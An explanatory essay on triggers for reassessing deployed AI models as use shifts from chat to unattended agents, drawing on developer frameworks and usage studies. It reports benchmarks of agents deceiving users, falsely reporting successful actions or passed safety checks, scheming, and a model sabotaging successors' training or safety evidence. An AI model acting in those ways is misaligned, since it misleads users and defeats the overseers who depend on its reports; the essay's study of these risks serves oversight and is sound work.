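# Triggers for reassessing AI risk after deployment as usage patterns change

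## What is a reassessment trigger, and why might a change in use call for one?

A reassessment trigger is a stated condition that requires someone to repeat or update a risk assessment of an AI model or system already in use. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, assess a model's risks before releasing it, partly to follow their own safety policies and partly to comply with laws such as the EU AI Act. The model then stays in use for months, sometimes years, while its developer may train it further or connect it to new tools, and its users may give it tasks the company did not anticipate. Triggers determine which of these changes require a reassessment, and how soon.

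It is harder to tell that a risk assessment is out of date when people change how they use a model than when the model itself changes, since a new version is plainly not the one that was tested. For example, a company may have tested a model mostly as a chat assistant and find a year later that customers leave it running overnight on their servers with permission to edit files and send email. Every test score may still be accurate, but the scores no longer support the conclusion the company drew from them.

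*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines assessment after release as comparing what happens in the world with the earlier risk analysis and looking for emerging risks. The comparison depends on what the earlier analysis contained.

### What an assessment before release contains

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed list of reassessment triggers. It sets out how makers of the most capable models can assess and reduce risk if they choose to comply with the AI Act by following the code. A company that signs it begins with threat models, which describe how the model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping an attacker break into critical infrastructure.

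Tests measure different things. Capability is what a model can do when testers work hard to get its best performance. Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given context, such as how often it deceives. An affordance is something that the model's surroundings let it do, through tools, credentials, internet access or running time. A model may be able to delete a company's database but rarely tend to do so, and lack the password it would need. Giving it the password would change the risk even if the model stayed the same.

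The assessment also covers safeguards: filters on the model's inputs and outputs, training to refuse certain requests, limits on who gets access.

Signatories of the code also have to record their assumptions about use in a Model Report, the document in which they explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They describe how they expect people to use the model, what they have assumed about its integration into other systems, and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

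Assumptions also enter through the choice of test prompts, where they are easier to miss. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), developers across the industry generally choose test prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts show how a model behaves under stress, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it misbehaves in ordinary work, because the mix of prompts there is different.

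### Four changes that can make it out of date

- The model changes. The developer trains it further or replaces it with a new version, and its capabilities or propensities may differ from those the testers measured.
- The developer makes a deployment change, meaning a change to how it offers an existing model. It might add tools, let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), or release the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.
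- Context drift occurs. This is a change in the mix of deployment contexts while the model and the product stay the same. A deployment context is the setting in which someone uses a model: the task, the user, the tools and permissions the model has, and the human supervision.
- The outside world changes. A rival releases a model that attackers can combine with this one, or someone publishes a new way around its safeguards.

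These changes often happen together. OpenAI warns that past conversations may no longer resemble future ones after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a seasonal shift. A new tool is a deployment change, and usage then drifts as people discover what the tool is good for. A world event or a season can change usage without any action by the developer.

Whether a change counts as a new system or as context drift also depends on whose product is being assessed. Suppose a hospital builds a triage assistant on a model it rents from a developer. The hospital has created a new system, but the only change for the developer is that slightly more of the model's use is now medical, which is context drift. A rule that applies to the hospital can therefore trigger a reassessment when a rule that applies to the developer does not.

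### Four forms of trigger

An event trigger fires when somebody takes a specific action, such as releasing a new version or adding a tool. Events are easy to date and to check afterwards. Drift rarely involves such an event, since it consists of many users each changing their habits a little. Organisations that deploy a model can define more specific events than its developer can. For example, *AI-GRACE* (2026), a proposed framework for organisations that use AI agents, calls for a targeted reassessment when the tools, scale or authority within a deployment change.

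A date trigger starts a reassessment after a fixed interval, whatever has happened. The reassessment will eventually detect context drift, provided that the people doing it examine how the system is used and do not simply rerun the old tests. With a six-month interval, however, a shift that begins at a random moment goes unexamined for three months on average.

A numerical threshold can reflect a change in use if it is based on a measure such as the number of users or the share of use in which no human supervises the model. The amount of computing power used in training is fixed once training ends, so a threshold based on it can't reflect later changes in use.

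The broadest trigger is new evidence that undermines the earlier assessment, whether from an incident, a new test or data on how people use the model. In principle, this trigger can respond to any of the four changes, but only if someone is looking for such evidence. *AI-GRACE* similarly notes that an absence of incidents is informative only if the monitoring could have revealed failures.

Actual trigger clauses tend to combine these forms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which staff review risk assessments periodically and repeat them when certain "pre-defined thresholds" are reached. The examples include significantly modified components, changed operating conditions, and a hazard that occurs with high severity or frequency. The periodic review is a date trigger, and a modified component is an event trigger. On a plain reading,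 changed operating conditions would include context drift, but the quoted wording has no numerical threshold for it and assigns nobody to notice it.

### How a change in use alters the risk

The effect of drift is easiest to see in a formula. Expected harm per interaction is a sum over deployment contexts:

expected harm per interaction = Σ (share of use × rate of harmful behaviour × severity)

Multiplying the result by the number of interactions gives total expected harm. Context drift changes only the shares, and a new model version changes the rates. A deployment change can change both, since a new tool attracts different work and lets the model do more damage in its existing work. A new attack raises the rate wherever attackers can use it.

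The following example is invented, and it treats all harmful acts as equally severe so that severity drops out.

| Context | Harmful acts per million interactions | Share of use before | Contribution before | Share of use after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Supervised coding | 10 | 4.5% | 0.45 | 15% | 1.50 |
| Unattended agents | 200 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 5% | 10.00 |
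| All use | | 100% | 2.40 | 100% | 12.30 |

The overall rate rises about fivefold, from 2.4 to 12.3 harmful acts per million interactions, although the model is the same. If the number of interactions doubles over the same period, the expected number of harmful acts rises about tenfold.

Unattended agents account for 9 of the 9.9 points of increase, although they make up only 5% of interactions after the shift. Moving 1.2 percentage points of use from chat to unattended agents would double the original figure. Someone who watched only the largest category would see chat fall from 95% to 80% and might reasonably conclude that the model was still mainly a chat assistant. The assumption of equal severity is also optimistic. If an unattended agent's harmful acts were ten times as severe, because nobody is there to stop them, total harm per interaction would rise about ninefold instead of fivefold.

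The closest published counterpart to this calculation comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is then an average over a real mix of conversations, so the weights come from actual use and nobody has to specify the contexts. The method can also isolate the effect of changed use. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Because the model is the same, any difference between the two rates comes from the conversations. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation their largest remaining forecast error would have been about 2.5-fold. The analysis left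 out business accounts, traffic from outside software and OpenAI's coding agent, so it could not detect a move from chat into agentic work.

Not every risk follows the formula so closely. The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on whether the model could help a determined person and whether the safeguards would stop it. Another ten million requests for cooking recipes don't change that, so a worst-case assessment stays valid through most changes in use of this kind. The EU code leans towards such assessments, since signatories define their risk tiers in terms of capability and may add propensities. But when harm arises in ordinary work, the total depends on the number and type of tasks. If an agent can falsely report that a safety check has passed, for example, each further task is another chance for that to happen. The same code lists the number of users and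 the level of human oversight among its possible sources of systemic risk. The value of a use-based trigger therefore depends on which of these risks it is meant to catch.

### Why the rates differ between contexts

Measured rates of deception also differ by context. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as agents, which carry out tasks step by step with tools. It defined deception as any false or misleading statement or action that misrepresents the situation in pursuit of the agent's objective, such as reporting a successful download after the tool had returned an error. The 1,532 tasks cover tool use, coding, and long-running work in which facts change along the way. Each task has a neutral version and one that adds an inducement, such as a threatened penalty, a reward or a gap in checking.

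On the neutral versions of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 behaved deceptively in 9.27% of tool tasks, 20.37% of coding tasks and 58.29% of long-running tasks. If its users moved from tool tasks to long-running ones, the rate would rise about sixfold. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied little across the same three types of task, at 2.20%, 1.60% and 1.50%, but rose to 36.80%, 31.70% and 47.81% when inducements were added. The same change in use could therefore matter a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another, unless the new work also brings more pressure or less checking.

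Xu and colleagues explain this partly by how easily someone can verify the outcome. Code comes with tests that quickly expose a false claim. In long-running work, the evidence is scattered over many steps, and an honest correction may mean reversing earlier commitments. The averages across the nine models fit this explanation. With inducements, the deception rate was 87.01% in long-running tasks, 51.34% in tool tasks and 37.28% in coding. Claude Opus 5 fits less well because it deceived more often in coding than in tool tasks. Incentives also matter. In the tool tasks, the prospect of a gain produced more deception than any other inducement for eight of the nine models.

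These percentages should not be used in the formula as they stand. They come from a model acting as judge, and although it agreed with human annotators in 97% of a 100-case sample, results on another test were very different. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put agents under pressure in everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, again with a model as judge. The judge found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in 472 runs, against 14.98% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tool tasks of Xu and colleagues, with inducements, the same two models had nearly equal rates of 36.04% and 36.80%.

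Research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals such as self-preservation, also found lower figures. Elstner reports baseline rates near zero in four realistic settings, though one model reached 3% in one of them. Instructions written to provoke scheming could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real agent products rarely did.

The contexts can also be too coarse. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) covers seven models across six stages of software work, and deception was most frequent in system design. A developer who counts all coding as one context would miss a shift from one stage to another, and would see only that the deception rate for coding had changed, without knowing why.

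### Contexts that nobody tested

Some contexts have not been tested, so there is no rate to put into the formula, and the true rate could be anything. Even a large test leaves room for doubt about rare behaviour. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calculates that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003%, or 30 per million, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations. A developer who sees no instance in such a sample can be fairly confident that the rate is below 30 per million, but can conclude little more. By the same arithmetic, if the behaviour never appears in 10,000 tests, its rate could still be as high as about 300 per million.

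Suppose the developer in the invented example had never measured the figure of 200 for unattended agents, and had only run 10,000 such interactions without seeing a harmful act. While unattended agents make up 0.5% of use, they could add between 0 and 1.5 harmful acts per million interactions overall. At 5% of use, they could add between 0 and 15. The uncertainty about the model's total harm has grown tenfold, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the model.

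Drift can therefore be a reason to reassess before anyone has evidence of more harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats a deployment context as an environment together with a use case. It recommends first establishing whether the context is high-stakes, then looking at the model's affordances and permissions. An untested context with narrow permissions may need only a few quick tests. If the model can move money or change medical records there, the developer can either measure the rate of harm or restrict what the model can do until that rate has been measured.

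## Does use change enough to matter while the model stays the same?

In the invented example above, unattended agents' share of use grew tenfold. Published usage data show shifts at least that large within a few months. It is harder to tell how much of this is context drift, because developers released better models and added features over the same months, and both can change how people use AI.

A clean test would follow one version of a model in one unchanged product, but none of the studies below does that. Nearly all of them also rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs of their own customers' conversations, which the companies' own models classify, so outsiders have to take the classifications largely on trust.

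### The move from chat to agents

The biggest change is that people have started handing whole tasks to agents instead of asking a chatbot questions. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured this with usage logs from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. They counted more than five times as many weekly Codex users on 1 June 2026 as on 1 January. Among people in outside organisations who used either ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3% used Codex in the four weeks to 11 June. That share was just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

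Counting users understates the change because people who take up agents use them heavily. Measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, Codex produced 63.3% of organisational users' output across the two products. The share was 16.5% for individual account holders and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff.

When a customer moves from an existing chat product to an existing agent, the deployment context changes even if the model and both products stay the same. But during this period OpenAI also launched Codex apps for Mac and Windows, opened Codex to free accounts and released an update for office work. The growth figures therefore mix context drift with deployment changes, and Johnston and colleagues do not separate the two.

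The tasks also got bigger. A model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request from a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests estimated to take at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

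Since this measure counts each user's largest request, it would rise even if people only sent more requests of the same kind. In a rough calculation that assumes identical users and independent requests, the eight-hour increase would require about 14 times as many requests, but the one-hour increase would require fewer than three times as many. The growth in very large tasks is therefore probably a real change in what people ask for. Johnston and colleagues attribute it to better models and users' growing experience, but don't estimate the share of each.

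Their comparison between groups is more informative about how context affects use. If use depended only on what the model can do, they argue, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways. In one week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point, while 67.4% of users in outside organisations never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI's staff have cheap access, training and colleagues who share tips. If other companies gain the same advantages, their use of an unchanged model could become more like that of OpenAI's staff, though a comparison from a single week cannot prove that it will.

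The fastest shift in the paper happened inside OpenAI. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex produced almost none of the AI output in January 2026 and about 20% in early April. Within a month its share had reached about 75%. OpenAI was promoting Codex to staff at the time through training sessions and feedback rounds. Training sessions don't change the model or the product, so any part of the jump they caused was context drift. But Codex was also improving, and a company's campaign among its own staff is a favourable case for rapid adoption.

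### How much freedom people give an agent

People can also change how closely they supervise an agent they already use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to separating this from the effect of new models. Anthropic timed how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked in interactive sessions before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The cut-off for the longest 0.1% of these stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

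The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, during those months. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it harder tasks, while the product kept improving.

This makes it unlikely that new models explain all of the change, but they could still explain much of it. Users don't all switch on release day, and those who do may need weeks to find out what the new model can handle, so gradual adoption would also produce a smooth curve. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a newsletter analysis from outside the AI companies, reports as a main finding that newer models such as Opus 4.7 increase the time agents can run on long tasks. It also found little supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns.

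From mid-January the longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returning from their holidays swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work. If so, this was also context drift, but towards less autonomy. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout, so anyone who tracked only the median would have missed both the rise and the fall in the longest turns.

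The figures on approval are more direct evidence of changing supervision. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A user who changes this setting gives the same model more freedom in the same product. Some of the difference may come from selection, since people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. The models also improved while these users gained experience.

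Overall supervision can change even if no one changes their habits. Suppose new and experienced users each account for half of all sessions. At the rates above, about 30% of sessions run on automatic approval. If growth slows and experienced users' share of sessions rises to 90%, that figure rises to 38%.

Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works well for code, where a user can usually undo a mistake, but less well when the first wrong action does the damage, such as sending a confidential file to a customer.

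Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. This sample is a snapshot, so it can't show change over time, but it suggests that human involvement would fall if customers moved to more complex work.

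The volume of use alone may have the same effect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many of them built tools to monitor the agents instead. New models and products contributed to this growth, and Anthropic is not a typical employer. But reading time is limited everywhere, so a person who runs six agents can't check each one as carefully as a person who runs one.

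### What people ask chatbots about

Chat use has also shifted, mostly towards private life. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use on consumer accounts. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages grew about 3.4-fold and other messages about eightfold. The sample was nearly a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, which a ChatGPT model sorted by topic and purpose (Harvard University, 2025).

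The change came mainly from existing users, so the arrival of new users with different interests doesn't explain most of it. But OpenAI released several new models during the year, so we can't separate the effect of context drift from the effect of those models.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series, covering messages on individual accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI (2026) commented that the balance between work and other use in the first quarter of 2026 had continued in line with past trends. Codex was growing fastest during that quarter, but the series excludes Codex and business accounts, so someone who monitored only these figures would have seen a steady trend and missed the move to agents.

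Anthropic's Economic Index shows smaller changes between editions, and not all of them are towards more autonomy. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) compares August with November 2025. By August, automated use, in which people hand over a task with little further input, had overtaken collaborative use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. By November, collaborative use was ahead again. Over the same period, the ten most common tasks among API customers grew from 28% to 32% of API traffic, so business use became more concentrated.

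The next edition drew on a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026. The share of collaborative conversations barely changed, from 52% to 53%, according to PPC Land, while automation fell sharply in the API data. PPC Land attributes that fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not reflect a change in behaviour. The edition also can't separate changes in how people use the same model from the effects of new models, because its sample covers 5 to 12 February, three months after the release of Opus 4.5 and at the same time as the release of Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026).

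Anthropic (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the mix of uses can change while the model stays the same. For its June 2026 edition, it sampled use continuously, down to the hour. The share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and new models cannot explain this change because it repeats every week. At weekends, people asked less about marketing copy and slide decks and more about medical issues, investments and emotional support. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

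These swings are large but predictable, and an assessment that used a full week of conversations would already include the weekend. They show that people can use the same model for quite different work from one day to the next, but not whether the yearly average is moving.

In the June edition, Anthropic also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in different products. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the gap arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kinds of task. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users choose Opus, the more capable model, more often, so Anthropic repeated the comparison for conversations that ran on Sonnet,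 a smaller model, and still found a gap of 0.26 points.

Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Different people may choose different products, so differences between users could explain some of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that a trigger tied to the launch of Claude Code would miss much of the change, because people who later move there from chat may supervise the model far less.

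### The case against a separate trigger

Even if all this evidence is correct, a trigger that responds to use may be unnecessary. The strongest reason is that the most important tests do not depend on how people normally use a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under section 3.1, testers try to draw out as much capability from a model as the attacker in their threat model could. They use the model's most powerful settings, a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that supplies tools and organises the model's steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, as an attacker would.

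The result of such a test stays valid through most changes in everyday use, as in the earlier example of biological weapons. The test is meant to find a maximum over all the ways of using the model, which stays the same when some of those ways become more common. The expected harm in the earlier formula does change, because it is an average weighted by how common each use is.

Anthropic's figures lend this some support, because they suggest that testing goes well beyond everyday use. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes or more. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, since METR's is the time a human would need and its own is the time the model ran. Still, it concludes that people give models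 less autonomy than the models can handle. On this view, users who delegate more are mostly using models in ways that testers have already examined.

Another argument against a separate trigger is that developers replace their models so quickly that each assessment is soon superseded anyway. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after three months, and OpenAI writes in its framework that it can deploy better models more often than ever. If every release brings a new assessment and releases come three months apart, a shift in use would go unassessed for six weeks on average, and a separate trigger would shorten that by a few weeks at most.

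Monitoring use also has drawbacks. Staff who build the system and investigate what it finds have less time to test safeguards. The conversations include medical questions and requests for emotional support, which many people would not want a company to analyse, even automatically. A crude trigger would also raise many false alarms, for example by firing every weekend if it were set to detect a ten-percentage-point rise in personal use.

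### What worst-case tests leave out

The argument from worst-case testing is sound for an attacker who seeks a model's help, but it does not cover a model that misbehaves without being asked. Such misbehavior depends on the model's propensities, and in the tests by Xu and colleagues, some models' rates of deception varied widely with the task.

A developer could try to extend worst-case testing to these rates by assuming that all use takes place in the most dangerous context, but few useful products would pass such a test. In the invented example, the assumed rate would be 200 harmful acts per million interactions, about 16 times the actual rate even after the shift. If the developer could accept that rate, no shift among the tested contexts would require a new assessment, although growth in the total number of interactions still might. The method also fails for contexts that nobody has measured,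 because the true maximum is then unknown.

Worst-case tests measure a model's capability, but the decision to release a capable model also depends on safeguards, and some safeguards depend on how people use the model. OpenAI's framework lists several claims a developer could make about a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. One is that AI and human oversight detects and prevents harmful actions. Another is that the model can't cause harm because its permissions are restricted. A user who turns on automatic approval or gives an agent a password weakens these claims, even though the capability test result stays the same.

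Changes in use can also make malicious users harder to detect. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, many of the most alarming actions, including attempts to steal credentials, seemed to come from security evaluations, but Anthropic could not tell for certain which were real. If more security firms use agents for legitimate tests, an attacker's requests will look less unusual, even though the attacker's capability has not changed.

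OpenAI is also cautious about its worst-case results, calling a single round of testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use (section 3.1). Its reason is that people keep finding better scaffolds and better ways to draw out a model's abilities. It commits to tracking these techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. One can fairly answer that this calls for a trigger based on new techniques, since a rise in recipe requests does not affect the lower bound.

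In practice, users discover some of the techniques that extend what a model can do. Codex lets them save instructions and connections to other tools as reusable "skills". Johnston and colleagues found that the share of active Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between 1 March and 11 June 2026. OpenAI supplied many of these skills, and users wrote others. Most are probably harmless, such as a template for a weekly report. But hundreds of thousands of users will try combinations of tools that a small test team did not think of, and some of those combinations may let the model do things it could not do in the tests.

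These tests mostly don't cover harms that build up slowly. To become one of the framework's Tracked Categories, the areas OpenAI tests most closely, a capability must create a risk of severe harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and meet other criteria such as being measurable and new. OpenAI left persuasion out of version 2 because it did not fit the criteria, and says it studies persuasion and users' emotional well-being elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to focus a policy on catastrophes, but it means that passing the tests is no evidence that reliance on the model is harmless.

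A chatbot might give slightly overconfident medical advice in one conversation in a thousand. No single reply would be severely harmful or useful to an attacker. But if the number of medical conversations grew eightfold, so would the number of people who receive bad advice. Harm may grow even faster if people come to trust the chatbot and stop checking its answers with a doctor. Tests of the model's maximum capability would not detect the growth in use or the drop in checking.

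### Whether the next release solves the problem

The argument from fast replacement is strongest when a developer examines current use before each release, because the new assessment then reflects changes in use since the last one. The simulations by Williams and colleagues do this for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, but they leave out business accounts, API customers and Codex users, where much of the move to agents took place.

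Some shifts are also too fast for an average delay of six weeks. At OpenAI, some departments went from about 20% of their output on Codex to about 75% within a month. The delay may be acceptable for a gradual change in what people chat about, but it is more worrying if thousands of agents have just gained access to company email.

A new model rarely replaces older ones completely. Opus served only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, according to Anthropic's June data, so a new assessment of Opus would not directly cover the other 90%. Businesses that have built software on one version of a model may keep using it as long as the developer offers it through the API, since switching means testing their software again. A release may also change how the older model is used. If the most active human users move to the new model and automated systems stay on the old one, a larger share of the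 old model's work will be unsupervised.

A new assessment can also rely on old assumptions. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, and writes that most deployments may need few new ones and little additional stress-testing. This saves effort when the deployments are similar. But reusing a safeguard also means keeping the original assumptions about how people use the model, and a safeguard that OpenAI tested on short chats may perform differently when an agent works for hours. If assessors check only whether each new model is riskier than the last, they can find no problem several times in a row while use moves far from what they first assumed.

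Frequent releases may make this worse. OpenAI says its faster release pace requires automated evaluations, with periodic deeper investigations. Automated tests are easy to repeat because the tasks stay the same, so they detect changes in the model well but are poor at detecting changes in its use. More releases therefore lead to more assessments, but perhaps not to more checks of whether the tests still match what people use the model for.

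### How far cost and privacy count against monitoring

Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears, because OpenAI and Anthropic already classify large samples of conversations for their economic research and publish the results. Risk assessors could use the same figures, though they would probably also need figures on permissions and supervision. The extra expense comes mainly from investigating changes and repeating tests.

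Privacy is a more serious constraint, because protecting it limits what a company can learn. Anthropic removes groups of similar actions from its results when they involve too few customers, so a dangerous use by a handful of people would not appear. It cannot reliably link separate API requests into a single session, and may not be able to see whether a customer's staff review the output later. OpenAI's estimates of task length cover only people who allow training on their data, who may not be typical.

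Aggregate monitoring of this kind is therefore best at detecting broad changes, such as a move to automatic approval or a rise in medical questions, but it is bad at finding a few malicious users. Worst-case tests have the opposite strengths.

### Which risks call for a trigger based on use

| Risk | What it mainly depends on | Effect of a shift in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the model to build a biological weapon | The most the model can do, and the safeguards against misuse | Very small, unless the shift reveals new techniques or weakens detection |
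| An agent deceives its user or damages files during normal work | How often this happens in each context, and the number of tasks | Large |
| Nobody stops an agent's harmful action in time | Permissions, approval settings and time to check | Large |
| People rely too much on advice or companionship | Who uses the model, for what, and how often | Large, though slow to appear |
| Criminals run many small frauds | The number of criminals, their success rate and the quality of detection | Moderate; detection gets harder if legitimate use looks similar |

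The sceptics are right about the first row, which covers much of what developers wrote their safety policies to prevent. A developer that repeated its biological weapons tests every time chat habits changed would waste effort. The sceptics' argument fails for agents that misbehave and for people's reliance on a model, because the size of the harm depends on quantities that worst-case tests don't measure.

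Cybersecurity risk depends on both what a model can do and how it is used. A worst-case test can show whether a model is capable of breaking into a well-defended network when an attacker tells it to. But an agent might also break into a system unasked because that was the quickest way to finish a task. The chance of that depends on how many agents are running, what access they have and whether anyone is watching them, and by mid-2026 all three were changing within months.

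## What makes AI developers reassess a model they have already released?

Developers usually reassess a released model because of something they have done themselves, such as launching a more capable model or adding a major feature. Anthropic also reviews all its public models at least every six months, whether or not anything has changed. OpenAI lists a model's use as a possible reason to reassess it, but only for models covered by the EU AI Act. Neither company promises to reassess an unchanged model immediately when customers begin to trust it with riskier work.

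Developers make commitments to reassess released models in their safety frameworks, which explain how they test for and reduce severe risks. Some frameworks are voluntary, while others exist to satisfy laws such as California's SB 53. Because the frameworks deal with catastrophes, a rise in bad medical advice would not set off even an ideal trigger.

### Anthropic's regular reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months (section 3.1). Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

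This is a date trigger, and it suits context drift fairly well. Anthropic reassesses even a model it has not changed for a year when it assesses its new ones, whereas a company that assesses only new releases would never reassess that model.

The wait can be longer than six months, though. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 January with a coverage date of 2 December, and customers start giving a model much riskier work on 3 December. The January report does not have to cover this shift. If the next report comes out on 1 July, almost seven months will have passed without a published assessment of it. On this schedule, the average wait is about four months for a shift that starts at a random time. Publishing every three months would reduce the average to about two and a half months.

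The reports will also show a shift in use only if Anthropic looks for one. Section 3.3 requires evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, a description of the safeguards, and an analysis of the remaining risk. It does not require figures on what people use a model for or how closely they supervise it. Anthropic could include such figures under "additional relevant factors", which covers anything else material, but it decides what belongs there. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the transparency of Risk Reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

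Whether Anthropic's reports cover a model that only its staff can use depends partly on how they use it. Anthropic includes such a model if it has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research. At a minimum, this includes any model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A report could therefore cover an internal model because staff had given it more freedom, even if the model itself hadn't changed. But this rule only determines which models a report covers and doesn't make the report due any sooner.

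### Would heavier reliance force an earlier report?

Anthropic's policy accounts for risk created by use. One row of its table of thresholds, under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

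How much people rely on a model and what it can access depend on how it is deployed, so a model could cross this threshold without changing. For example, a government agency might first use a model to summarise documents, and a year later let the same model approve software changes across its networks while staff rarely check the results. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, and says it may later apply to governments.

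Suppose the agency's reliance crossed the threshold a week after Anthropic published a Risk Report. For this row of the table, Anthropic plans to use its Risk Reports to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. Each report must also discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic could do all of this in the next scheduled report. The table also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following that standard alone.

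Anthropic's policy provides for analyses ahead of schedule in two situations, one of which is when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. In the agency example, Anthropic has deployed nothing new, so it does not have to do an early analysis.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of all the models it has publicly analysed. Only risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research count, as in the regular reports. Because the requirement depends on risks rather than capabilities, a change in how a model is used could be enough to require an analysis. For instance, if staff gave a previously unanalysed model access to Anthropic's training systems, its risk could rise sharply while its capabilities stayed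 the same.

The clause is less clear about models Anthropic has already analysed. Read literally, it cannot apply to them, since a model's risks can't exceed those of a group that includes it. Anthropic could instead compare a model's present risk with the risk it described earlier, which would fit the clause's purpose better, but the wording does not require this.

Heavier reliance by customers therefore does not require Anthropic to act before the next regular report. Anthropic might have to act sooner if its own reliance grows, but the 30-day period begins only once it has made its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one.

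Anthropic has reasonable grounds for treating its own use of a model differently from its customers' use. It can see what its own staff let a model do, but it often can't tell whether a customer checks the model's work. It also considers sabotage inside AI companies the more immediate danger. Still, if the threshold comes to apply to governments and other customers, Anthropic will have no early trigger for the group whose use is hardest for it to observe.

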